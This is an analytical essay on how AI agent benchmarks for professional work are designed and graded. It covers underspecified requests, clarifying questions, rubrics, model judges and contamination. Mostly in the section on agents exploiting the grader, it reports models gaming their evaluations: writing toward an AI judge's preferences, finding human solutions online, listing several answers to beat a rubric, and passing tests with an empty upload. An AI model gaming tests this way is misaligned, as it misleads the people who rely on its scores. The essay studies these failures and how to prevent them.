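To test how much GDPval's detailed requests help a model, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI shortened the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length. They removed details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Expert graders found that GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts and struggled in particular to work out the missing context. The researchers show the size of the drop only in a chart. They also used an earlier version of the task set, so the result isn't comparable with GPT-5's 39.0% at launch.

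Even so, the experts didn't think the original prompts were unrealistically helpful. They rated 89% as well specified, meaning that the instructions closely matched the clarity and detail they would expect in real work. They rated 8% as underspecified and 3% as overspecified.

These findings are compatible because the experts judged requests that somebody had already written. A lot of work starts earlier, with a complaint or a vague remark in a meeting that the worker has to turn into a task. The ratings are therefore good evidence that GDPval's prompts resemble detailed requests, but weak evidence that most work arrives in that form. The shortened prompts may also be harder to work from than real short requests. A manager can write "same as last quarter, please" to a colleague who remembers last quarter, but GPT-5 had no such memory.

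Sometimes the request is clear but the client has asked the wrong question. In an example from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly answered that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but it didn't mention that she would lose the break around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale fell through. A grader who checked only the answer to her question would have given it full marks.

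Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of missing information more systematically in *LHAW*. They took tasks that agents could already do, had a language model delete one or two details, and ran the agents again, with and without a simulated user to ask. On one set of 100 tasks involving software tools, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 100% to 47% without a user to ask, and to 78% with one. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

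| What is missing | Illustration | Success without asking | Success with asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Write the summary," but for whom? | 42% | 73% |
| Constraint | "List top customers," but by what measure? | 37% | 78% |
| Input | "Use the latest dataset," but where is it? | 41% | 84% |
| Context | "Send the report to the team," but which team? | 92% | 92% |

The test's design partly explains the fall. Pu and colleagues filled half the set with tasks that agents had always failed without the deleted detail, so the result doesn't show how often incomplete requests at work lead to failure. They also found that describing a detail vaguely can be worse than leaving it out. A phrase like "the file" often led agents to make a confident wrong guess, whereas a missing detail may be easier to notice.

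### Asking a colleague

An agent that can ask questions must still notice when it needs to. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 software and database tasks. Annotators hid three to five essential facts in each task or made them ambiguous or contradictory. One task, for example, is to count the "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races, with no definition of "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague who knows the answers.

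With all the facts supplied, the four models tested passed 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the software tasks. When they had to ask for missing facts, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed about 39% of the database tasks and 9% of the software tasks. The GPT models rarely asked. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more on the database tasks, but its questions were often too broad.

Agents could get every fact by asking about everything, but they would be tiresome to work with. The researchers therefore score the questions with the formula

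2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of questions that were relevant and recall is the share of hidden facts the agent obtained. An agent that asks 50 questions to obtain four of five facts has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, and scores 14.5%.

One experiment fits Suchman's account of plans. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 obtained 61% of the hidden facts when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the instructions. Most gaps became visible only after the work began, so a worker who asks all their questions at the start would miss them.

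Agents may fail fewer than nine out of ten vague requests in an office, despite the low pass rates, because Trinh and colleagues chose facts that an agent could neither guess nor do without, whereas many gaps in real requests are harmless. The models are also from early 2026. When the researchers trained a small model to ask better questions in one kind of task, it also improved in the other, so newer models may have become much better at asking for missing facts.

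### Interruptions and changed minds

Most benchmarks give the agent its instructions only once, whereas office workers get new instructions as they work. Partway through the job, the finance manager may tell the clerk that cash is short and that she should also hold every invoice that isn't due until next month. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that goals may change while people work on a project, and that people may not agree afterwards on whether it was done well.

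Barres and colleagues found changing conditions in 45 of the 522 benchmarks they examined and timing constraints, such as deadlines or waiting for a reply, in 34. These counts measure how often builders include such conditions, not how well agents handle them. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a vending business with late deliveries and hostile suppliers, but no boss changes the plan.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) made the closest measurement in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They gave agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing detail partway through, in a message such as "By the way, I should have mentioned" followed by the correct file format. When the goal was unclear, agents that never received the detail succeeded on 40% of tasks. Agents that received it a tenth of the way through succeeded on 78%, almost as many as those with complete instructions. Success fell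 to 50% when the detail came 30% of the way through, and after 70% of the task it no longer helped. Information about missing data sources, by contrast, helped until about halfway through, but agents that received it at the very end did worse than agents that never received it.

The samples were small, and learning a detail late isn't quite the same as having the goal change, but the pattern is still a problem for agents that wait to ask. On tasks from TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

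Interruptions might also favor the agent. A person who stops to answer the phone can lose their place, while an agent can keep a complete record of what it has done. A benchmark without interruptions could understate an agent's advantage on work that is constantly interrupted.

### Living with the result

A clerk who pays a bill twice has to ask for the money back. An agent's test ends when it submits its work, so it doesn't have to deal with its mistakes afterward, and the grader may not notice them either.

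Software engineering offers some evidence that automated tests miss part of what the job requires. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), software maintainers reviewed code from five models on 95 tasks. The code had passed the benchmark's automated tests, but the maintainers would not have accepted many of the changes. METR adjusted for the fact that reviewers sometimes reject good human code too. *METR research update algorithmic vs holistic evaluation* had already reported the same problem on 18 tasks with early-2025 agents, whose code often worked but wasn't usable as it stood because of poor formatting, missing tests or low general quality.

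A test could measure some of the trouble that such code causes later if each task started from the agent's work on the previous one, as it does within a project in DeliverBench.

### Why fuzzy tasks drop out

Benchmark builders also lose some kinds of work when they choose which tasks to keep. Drawing on Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work at a command line, *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) recommends tasks that are correct, solvable, verifiable, well specified and "hard for interesting reasons". *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) counts a task as valid only if a program can check success without subjective judgment. These rules help prevent meaningless scores from bad checks, but they also exclude tasks whose goals are unclear or whose results are hard to check.

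There are reasons to expect models to do better on tasks that a program can score than on other tasks, which would raise their benchmark scores. An agent that can check its own work can keep trying until it succeeds. AI companies can also train models on tasks that a program can score, which gives the models practice at the kind of work that benchmarks contain.

Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of clean tasks and 30% of fuzzy ones. In a job where 60% of the tasks are clean, its success rate is

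0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 30% = 66%

In a benchmark where 95% of the tasks are clean, it is

0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 30% = 87%

The benchmark overstates the model's success at the job by 21 points, even if every task in it is realistic. It can also understate progress. If the next model doubles its success on fuzzy tasks to 60%, its success at the job rises by 12 points, from 66% to 78%, but its benchmark score rises by only 1.5 points.

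These numbers are invented. Getting real ones would require grading a fair sample of fuzzy work, which benchmarks leave out because it is hard to grade. METR's work on how long a task AI can complete gives a rough idea of the direction. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work and reports that agents did worse on the messier ones. METR rated messiness by 16 factors, such as whether a mistake is irreversible. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in METR's March 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks. Those models are long out of date. A review of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that models improved about as fast on messy tasks as on neat ones. If that still holds, a benchmark of clean tasks can show roughly how fast AI is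 improving while overstating what AI can do at any given time.

There is some evidence against the argument. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used GPT-5.4 to rate properties of METR's tasks and found that simple, measurable properties did not explain well which tasks are hard for models. However, the analysis covered only tasks already in METR's collection, so it missed the fuzziest work. A property that matters a great deal across all work can still explain little within a set of tasks that hardly vary in it.

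### Comparing what the work requires with what the score checks

Hua and colleagues propose that benchmark builders report four things about every test. The right-hand column applies their proposal to the clerk's invoices.

| Field | Question | The invoice test |
|---|---|---|
| Represented activity | Which work does the task represent? | Inspecting records |
| Tested setting | What does the agent have, and where does the work begin and end? | 60 invoices with orders and delivery notes, but no colleagues |
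| Required work product | What does the next person need? | A list of invoices to hold, with a reason for each |
| Evaluated result | What does the grader check? | Whether the right two invoices are on the list |

An agent could pass this test by giving the right invoices and inventing the reasons. If the instructions ask for reasons, Hua and colleagues would call this an evaluation gap, and the builder should either check the reasons or claim less for the score. If the company's auditors would also want a signed copy but nothing in the test mentions one, the omission is a scope boundary. The score is still valid, but it doesn't cover that part of the job.

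They applied the four fields to one public task from each of GDPval, APEX-SWE and OfficeQA Pro, a test of questions about US Treasury documents. In all three, the grading covered less than the work required. The OfficeQA Pro task asks for a comparison of inflation-adjusted defense spending in two different years. The grader checks only the final number, so a model that remembered or guessed it would pass a test meant to measure reasoning from documents. The GDPval task asks for a form to assess the risk of applicants for federal grants. The prompt requires the form to work for every type of applicant, but the public rubric doesn't check this. An expert comparing two forms might still notice if one didn't meet the requirement.

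In their audit of 25 APEX-SWE tasks, tests usually checked the content fully when the agent had to produce a single record or value. Of the 13 tasks with gaps, 11 required a collection of records. In one, a script that never opened the support system and uploaded an empty table passed all 14 tests. Such gaps can be easy to close. One extra check, which compared the uploaded rows with the original file, was enough to catch the script that scrambled email addresses.

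The researchers examined only one task each from GDPval and OfficeQA Pro, so they can't say how common the gaps are in those benchmarks.

### When the test is harder than the job

A test can also be unfairly hard. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) defines a valid task as one an agent can solve if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. The empty table violates the "only if" part. The "if" part fails when a capable agent cannot succeed, for example because the answer key for the hinge invoice depends on a phone call the agent can't find out about.

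Software benchmarks often leave out context that a person doing the job would have. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding test, are broken. Some prompts omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce, and some tests accept only one of several correct solutions. The tasks come from public software projects, where people had often settled the details in long discussions. A contributor who took part would know what the tests require, but the agent gets only a short description. SWE-Lancer's agents lacked their colleagues' comments for a similar reason. OpenAI also found tests that were too lenient, so correcting all the errors would not necessarily raise every score. OpenAI no longer recommends using the benchmark.

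A broader automated check, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), found serious problems in more than a quarter of the tasks across 168 benchmarks. Removing the flawed tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 by nearly 10%. So when every agent fails a task, the cause may be a flaw in the task rather than the limits of AI. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) calls this "fake-hardness" and recommends finding out why agents fail before treating a task as beyond their abilities.

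Putting every requirement into the instructions can spoil the task. Suppose a tester asks an agent to write a small program that saves old versions of a project's files. An experienced developer would make sure the program can't overwrite files outside the project. If a hidden test checks for this, the agent can fail over something nobody mentioned, but if the instructions mention it, the test no longer shows whether the agent would have thought of it. A reasonable compromise is to leave out a requirement only if a competent professional would know it, or if the agent can find it in the files or ask someone.

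### What a simulated manager can and can't fix

A simulated manager makes that compromise possible, because the agent can start with a short, realistic request and ask for the rest. The builder can then, without making the task impossible, test whether the agent asks about the hinges.

Simulated customers are easier to work with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people who played customers in the same 165 tasks. The models were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and pushed back less when a conversation went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they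 were on moderately difficult ones, so testers can't correct for the bias by adjusting every score by the same amount.

The manager's availability matters too. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help or that the user was a busy executive. It asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second, where it also gained less from the simulated user. Neither setting is right for every office, so the builder should report which one the test uses.

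Comparing versions of the same task can make the results easier to interpret. Barres and colleagues suggest keeping the technical work roughly constant while varying the organizational conditions. For the invoices, one version could put the hinge agreement in an email, and another could leave it with the purchasing manager. An agent that passes the first and fails the second can check invoices but has trouble finding the information it needs.

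A simulated manager can use only what the test's builder wrote down. If the clerk never told the builder about the corridor conversation that settled the new price for the hinges, the simulated purchasing manager will reply to an agent that asks about them that nobody agreed to a new price. The agent will then put a valid invoice on hold, and the answer key will mark that as correct.

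## Grading work that has no single right answer

A program could check whether the bookkeeping clerk's list names the right two invoices. But the finance manager also wants a reason for each hold, and two good clerks would word the reasons differently and might disagree about whether to mention the forty cents. A grader has to accept all the good versions and reject the bad ones. Benchmark builders mostly use five methods for this.

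| Method | For the invoice list | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic test or final-state check | A program looks for the two invoice numbers | Invented reasons, or a list that nobody can follow |
| Rubric | A grader answers ten yes-or-no questions about the list | Anything the rubric's writer didn't think of |
| Pairwise comparison | The finance manager picks the better of two lists, without knowing who wrote them | Whether either list is good enough to use |
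| Model judge | A language model does the grading | Whatever the model itself overlooks or unfairly prefers |
| Expert acceptance | The finance manager decides whether to use the list as it is | How close a rejected list came, and whether another manager would have accepted it |

A model judge can apply a rubric, compare two lists, or accept or reject a single list, so its weaknesses add to those of the method it uses.

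### Code that passed its tests

Automatic tests suit software better than most work, because a program can run the code and check what it does. METR has measured how much such tests miss by asking people whether they would accept the same code. In its *Research Update*, from August 2025, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects. The projects' developers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each task, or 1.3 hours on average. METR ran the agent's code against tests that the developers had written for their own solutions and that the agent couldn't see.

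The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its runs (±19 points). METR's researchers then read 15 of its submissions, each for a different task, and found that none could have been merged into the project's official code without more work. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't properly do what the task required. METR estimated that a developer would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four, about a third of the time the original work took. The code could therefore still have saved time, though less than the full amount an employer would have expected from the test results alone.

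The reviewers in that study were not maintainers of the two projects, the people who decide what goes into them. For a larger study in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers from the scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest projects. They reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real software problems. Nearly all the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. METR mixed in 47 of the original human solutions and didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change.

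The projects had originally merged all 47 human solutions, but this time the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Their standards may have changed, or they may disagree with one another about style, since on average they rated the human solutions as about 90% of the way to being acceptable. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so an acceptance rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%.

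The adjusted scores were still about 24 percentage points below the models' scores on the automatic tests. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency. Acceptance rates also seemed to improve more slowly than test scores, but that result depended on which models METR included. The maintainers also looked at 31 changes, across 27 tasks, that had failed the tests, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

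The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because they had a single attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after comments from a maintainer. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Including human solutions is useful in other fields too. If experts reject a third of work that other experts once accepted, an acceptance rate of 60% could mean that a model is nearly as good as a professional. Few benchmarks that measure acceptance include unlabeled human work, so their readers can't tell how a model's acceptance rate compares with a professional's.

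### How GDPval's experts compared deliverables

No program can check whether a sales presentation is persuasive, so for GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI had people who worked in the relevant occupation compare the deliverables. Each grader received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained the ranking in writing. Nine comparisons per task add up to 1,980 for each model across the 220 public tasks. At a little over an hour per comparison, that is about a year of full-time work for one person.

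The written explanations are a large part of what OpenAI paid for. The researchers sorted them into groups and found that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, while its competitors lost mostly because they missed instructions. Developers can act on this information, which a win rate alone doesn't provide.

The graders could sometimes guess which deliverable came from an AI system. OpenAI had removed the models' names from the file names but left the style and content unchanged. OpenAI's own models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Such clues could have unconsciously influenced graders who distrust or admire AI. Rewriting every deliverable in a neutral style would have hidden the clues, but style is also part of what clients pay for.

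### What 71% agreement shows

To find out how consistent the graders were, Patwardhan and colleagues turned each judgment into a number: 1 if the grader preferred the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with scores H₁ and H₂, the agreement is

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Agreement between two graders is scored 1 if both prefer the model's work, 0 if they have opposite preferences, and 0.5 if one has a preference and the other judges it a tie. Average agreement between pairs of experts who graded the same deliverable was 70.8%. OpenAI also trained an automated grader, a version of GPT-5 that makes the same comparisons, and its average agreement with the experts was 65.7%.

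Two graders who each tossed a coin would agree 50% of the time, and so would a grader who called everything a tie when compared with one who never did. The experts' agreement of 70.8% is 20.8 points above that baseline, and the automated grader's 65.7% is 15.7 points above it, or about three quarters as far.

Chance agreement is even higher when one side usually wins. If two graders each picked a weak model's work over an expert's one time in eight, at random, they would agree 78% of the time (0.125² + 0.875²). This may be one reason agreement in GDPval was highest for the least capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues add that these models' work is easier to tell apart from an expert's.

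When graders agree only 71% of the time, a single verdict is unreliable. In OpenAI's review of GPT-5's losses, about 23% of the ratings favored the model's version. The average over 1,980 comparisons is much more reliable, provided the experts disagree for random reasons, such as tiredness. But averaging doesn't remove a preference that most graders share. If accountants as a group are too impressed by tidy spreadsheets, hiring more of them makes the average more precise but leaves it biased, and the shared preference also makes them agree more often.

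The automated grader agreed with the experts less often on work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that models often favor their own responses. The average agreement of 65.7% doesn't show this weakness, which would affect a comparison between OpenAI's models and a competitor's. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from automated grading, for example because they required finding music online or running programming languages other than Python. It still recommends using human experts to grade the work.

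### Rubrics and partial credit

A rubric makes grading faster and shows where a deliverable fell short, but it may be worse at showing which of two deliverables is better. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 legal tasks. Language models produced work at three deliberately different levels of quality, and practicing attorneys provided about 1,500 rubric scores and 1,500 pairwise judgments. The pairwise judgments put the work in nearly the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 out of a possible 1, and the rubric scores did substantially worse. The same was true when language models did the grading. However, graders may notice a deliberate difference in overall quality more easily than one wrong clause in an otherwise excellent contract, which they would catch with a rubric that covers that clause.

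Rubrics also fail in ways their writers could have prevented. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes several common faults, including requirements that no criterion covers and weights that let a response score well despite failing the main part of the task. The invoice rubric has the second fault, because an agent could miss the duplicate bill and still get 90%.

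Even with a sound rubric, the score depends on how the builder combines the criteria. Epoch's 65% score for rejected work is an example. If a model meets each of 20 criteria 97% of the time, independently of the others, its average rubric score is 97%, but only about 54% of its reports (0.97²⁰) meet all 20.

Benchmark builders disagree about which number to report. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a test of professional spreadsheets, ranks models by the share of attempts that meet every criterion. *KWBench* (2026) gives no points if a deliverable fails any mandatory criterion, and otherwise calculates

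0.40 + 0.35 × (share of good-to-have criteria met) + 0.25 × (share of ideal criteria met)

An analysis that meets all the mandatory criteria, half of the good-to-have ones and none of the ideal ones would score 0.575. *KWBench* argues that a financial model with the wrong discount rate does harm even if it is well written, so giving it partial credit would reward fluent writing and hide the mistake.

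*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, argues for partial credit. Four of the models it tested earned full marks in only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, so a pass-or-fail score would have made them look almost identical. As a compromise, it lets task authors mark some criteria as essential. An agent that fails one can still earn points for the rest, but only up to a limit, such as 0.60.

Whether to give partial credit depends on who will use the score. An employer who wants to stop checking the work needs to know how often the model gets everything right, while a researcher comparing two weak models learns more from partial credit. Publishing both scores takes little extra effort. *FrontierChallenge* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, reports a full-completion rate and an average score.

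All-or-nothing grading can also fail an answer for a trivial fault. In one ShellBench task, described by Koc and colleagues, an assistant had to choose a restaurant that every guest could reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that supported the choice. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant, but only 152 met all nine criteria. Another 331 failed only because they didn't name the right files, and they got the same grade as an answer recommending a restaurant that was closed for a private event. A user who asked for the sources could fairly be annoyed, but most could still have used the recommendation. When Koc and colleagues left out the criteria about sources and outdated information, OpenAI's Codex moved from fourth place to first in the ranking of harnesses.

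Some benchmarks set a passing score below 100%, and the share of runs that pass then depends heavily on the exact cutoff. *EverydayBench* (2026), which grades everyday digital work, is one example.

| Score needed to pass | Runs that pass |
|---|---|
| 75% | 53.9% |
| 85% (the official cutoff) | 31.7% |
| 95% | 7.4% |

The models' ranking hardly changed for cutoffs between 75% and 90%, so it is somewhat reliable. But the figure in the claim that agents "complete 32% of the tasks" depends largely on the cutoff the builders chose.

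### Language models as judges

A model judge can grade thousands of deliverables overnight and regrade them when the rubric changes. Several 2026 studies compared model judges with people. In *LexRubric* (2026), a judge and three legal experts each decided whether legal writing met particular criteria. Koc and colleagues made the same comparison on everyday assistant tasks, with annotators who couldn't see the judge's verdicts. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compared a panel of three models with three financial analysts on 4,052 decisions about research reports.

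Most of these studies also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

ShellBench's judge and annotators passed most criteria, so they would have agreed about 60% of the time by chance. They actually agreed 89.9% of the time, which gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.75.

| Benchmark | What the judge decided | Agreement with people | Kappa |
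|---|---|---|---|
| LexRubric | Whether legal writing meets one criterion | 79.4% | 0.59 |
| FinResearchBench II | Whether a financial report meets one criterion | 84.8% | 0.69 |
| ShellBench | Whether an assistant's work meets one criterion | 89.9% | 0.75 |
| GDPval | Which of two deliverables is better | 65.7% | Not reported |

The financial analysts agreed with one another on only 81.1% of decisions, slightly less than they agreed with the models. This is strong evidence that a model can replace an analyst for narrow questions, such as whether a report gives a particular figure. GDPval's graders had to judge each deliverable as a whole, and both people and models agreed much less on those judgments.

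Some questions are too vague for anyone to answer consistently. Before testing judges on agents' work, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) audited 300 rubrics and removed criteria that called for personal preference, depended on missing information or combined several conditions. Removing these makes the test fairer, but a judge that does well on the remaining criteria could still be poor at the questions of taste and judgment that make some jobs hard.

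A judge that grades single criteria well can still grade whole deliverables unreliably. If it wrongly fails 3% of the criteria that a deliverable meets, a perfect deliverable with 20 criteria has a 46% chance of failing under all-or-nothing grading. In ShellBench, annotators confirmed 186 of the judge's 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails, so one in five of the fails they checked was wrong. When Koc and colleagues had the judge grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six passed in some runs and failed in others. *FrontierChallenge* runs its judge three times on each criterion and averages the results. This reduces random variation, but a judge that misapplies a tax rule will probably do so all three times.

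Agreement among several judges doesn't help much if they agree for the wrong reason. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested whether clearer rubrics make model judges more accurate. With clearer rubrics, the judges agreed more with one another but no more with people than before. A benchmark that reports only how often its judges agree could therefore look more reliable after a change that didn't make its grades more accurate.

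Judges can also favor a deliverable for irrelevant reasons. *DesignTaste* (2026), a benchmark of visual design, cites 2023 research on biases toward an answer's position, its length and the judge's own writing. Testers can detect the position bias by swapping the order of the two deliverables and asking the judge again. Length is harder to correct for, because a longer report may be more complete. *Xpertbench* (2026) warns that a judge may reward a style close to its own training data rather than professional merit, and tries to prevent this by showing the judge examples graded by experts.

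ShellBench's judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the models it graded. Sol's own attempts passed 61.4% of the time, compared with 62.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 61.9% for Claude Fable 5.2. Narrow criteria leave little room for favoritism, but even a small bias could change the order of models about a point apart. Having judges from other companies regrade a sample would show whether bias affects the ranking.

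A more basic problem is that a deliverable can meet a rubric's criteria and still reach the wrong result. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) tested this on tasks whose final answers a program could verify. Rubric scores from four model judges had a correlation of only 0.36 with the rate of correct answers. Just 34.2% of runs in the top tenth by rubric score got the answer right. Runs with very high scores were more likely to succeed, but small differences between moderate scores meant little.

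### Choosing between research proposals

Research proposals are an extreme case because nobody can verify which idea is better until someone carries it out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

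The discussions mattered because some disagreements came from one person misreading a proposal. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussions, 68% for revised scores they were highly confident in, and 77% for the final set of 92 pairs, which includes only those whose scores differed by at least two points. The human answer key is therefore far from certain, even without the close calls.

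Claude Fable 5 chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs, narrowly better than chance. Baig and colleagues could not distinguish any other model's result from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the order of the models is weak evidence of which is better.

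A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance, since the researchers seemed to spend only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. More time might well help both. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, models may have given too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

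A judge this weak would hide real differences between the models it grades. Suppose one model's proposals are truly better than another's in 70% of pairs. A judge that is right 60% of the time would report that the better model won

0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 54%

of the comparisons. A judge that is right 77% of the time would report about 61%. Both figures assume that the judge's errors are random. If it systematically preferred longer proposals, say, it could even pick the wrong winner.

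### When agents exploit the grader

Systematic grading errors become more serious when AI companies train models by rewarding high scores, as they often do. If a judge gives extra credit for length, the trained model will write longer reports whether or not anyone wants them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. This is one commentator's impression, but a benchmark graded only by a model could not easily test it, because the behavior would raise the score.

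Agents have also found shortcuts unrelated to style. In METR's first study, an agent sometimes found the human developer's solution online because the projects were public. The test results alone wouldn't have revealed this, but METR read through what the agent had done and excluded those runs. In APEX-Agents, the models that gave several answers to single-answer questions exploited a rubric that checked only whether the right answer appeared.

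*GDP.xlsx* closes that loophole in many of its rubrics by pairing a criterion that requires every correct item with one that forbids any additional item. An agent that listed all 60 of the clerk's invoices would meet the first criterion, because the duplicate bill is among them, but fail the second. Every rubric also requires something to be present, so an empty submission can't pass.

Models can't tailor their work as easily to grading criteria they haven't seen, which is why METR didn't show the agent its tests. But hiding the criteria may become somewhat less useful as models see more benchmarks in training, because rubrics for similar work tend to include similar criteria.

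Another defense is to combine grading methods so that fooling one of them gains little. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, programs alone grade 90 of the 100 tasks, and the criteria that a model judges carry only 0.85% of the total weight. This makes the score hard to inflate with polished writing, but qualities that only a reader can judge count for almost nothing. For the invoice list, a program could check the invoice numbers, a model could compare the stated reasons with the records, and the finance manager could read a sample.

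Testers can also use the sample to correct the judge's score. Suppose a model judge passes 60% of 1,000 invoice lists. The finance manager regrades 100 of them, chosen at random, and passes 48, while the judge had passed 60 of the same 100. Subtracting the 12-point difference gives an estimate of 48% for the whole set, although with only 100 lists the correction is uncertain by several points. Testers should calculate the correction separately for each model, in case the judge grades models from its own family more leniently. They should also repeat the audit when new models arrive, because those models may have learned to produce work that the judge passes and a human grader wouldn't.

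An audit of a grader is more useful if it counts wrong work that passed separately from correct work that failed. *RubricCraft* (2026), a study of rubrics for spreadsheet tasks, reports both rates, along with how often a grader changes its verdict when it grades the same file again. If the grader fails a correct list, the furniture manufacturer's finance manager spends a few minutes rereading it, but if it passes a wrong one, the company could pay a supplier twice.

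## How job-based scores compare with exam-style benchmarks and with effects at work

Multiple-choice exams cost little to run, and their grading is certain enough that nobody has to recheck a sample of answers. Job-based tests are closer to real work, but they cost more and their grading is less certain. Whether the added realism justifies these drawbacks depends on what job-based scores add to exam scores, and on how well either kind of score predicts what happens when people use AI in their jobs.

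### Cost, precision and leaks

In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) estimate that the requests in GDPval cost more than $500,000 to produce. They had language models write short test questions for 43 of GDPval's 44 occupations for less than $1,000. They acknowledge that GDPval's tasks are better, because those tasks ask for finished products such as a legal brief and test whether a model can use tools. A good exam can be expensive too. According to a podcast from Epoch AI, GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, needed many experts to review the questions and try answering one another's.

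Unlike exam questions, job-based tasks can also degrade over time. Brand and Burnham found two public GDPval tasks with dead links, and they expect more links to break.

Job-based tests usually have fewer tasks than exams have questions, so their scores are less precise. For a pass rate p on n tasks, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

| Test | Tasks | Pass rate | Margin of error |
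|---|---|---|---|
| *GDP.xlsx*, best model | 70 | 38.3% | ±11 points |
| Remote Labor Index, best model | 240 | 15.8% | ±5 points |
| An exam with 2,000 questions | 2,000 | 50% | ±2 points |

Running a model several times on the same 70 spreadsheets would reduce the effect of chance, but the score would still depend on which 70 the builders picked. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists a much larger job-based test, Harvey LAB, with 1,749 legal tasks. Gemini 4 Argon leads with 27.4%, and the next four models score between 22.4% and 23.0%. The published margin for the leader is ±5.4 points, but the formula gives about ±2 for that many tasks, so Mercor may have run the models on only part of the set. With either margin, the next four models are too close to rank reliably. Many builders publish no margin. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks, of which only 16% gave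 uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

A test built from real work can still leak. Once tasks are public, an AI company can train on them, deliberately or by collecting them along with the rest of the web. Surge AI keeps 67 of the 70 tasks in *GDP.xlsx* private for this reason, and only 10 of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects are public. By contrast, Mercor published all 480 of the original APEX-Agents tasks. The best score on them roughly doubled between February and September 2026. Better models probably account for most of the rise, but outsiders can't rule out that training on the tasks contributed. Mercor reported a best score above 80% on the revised version in its newsletter, so that version also has little room left to show improvement.

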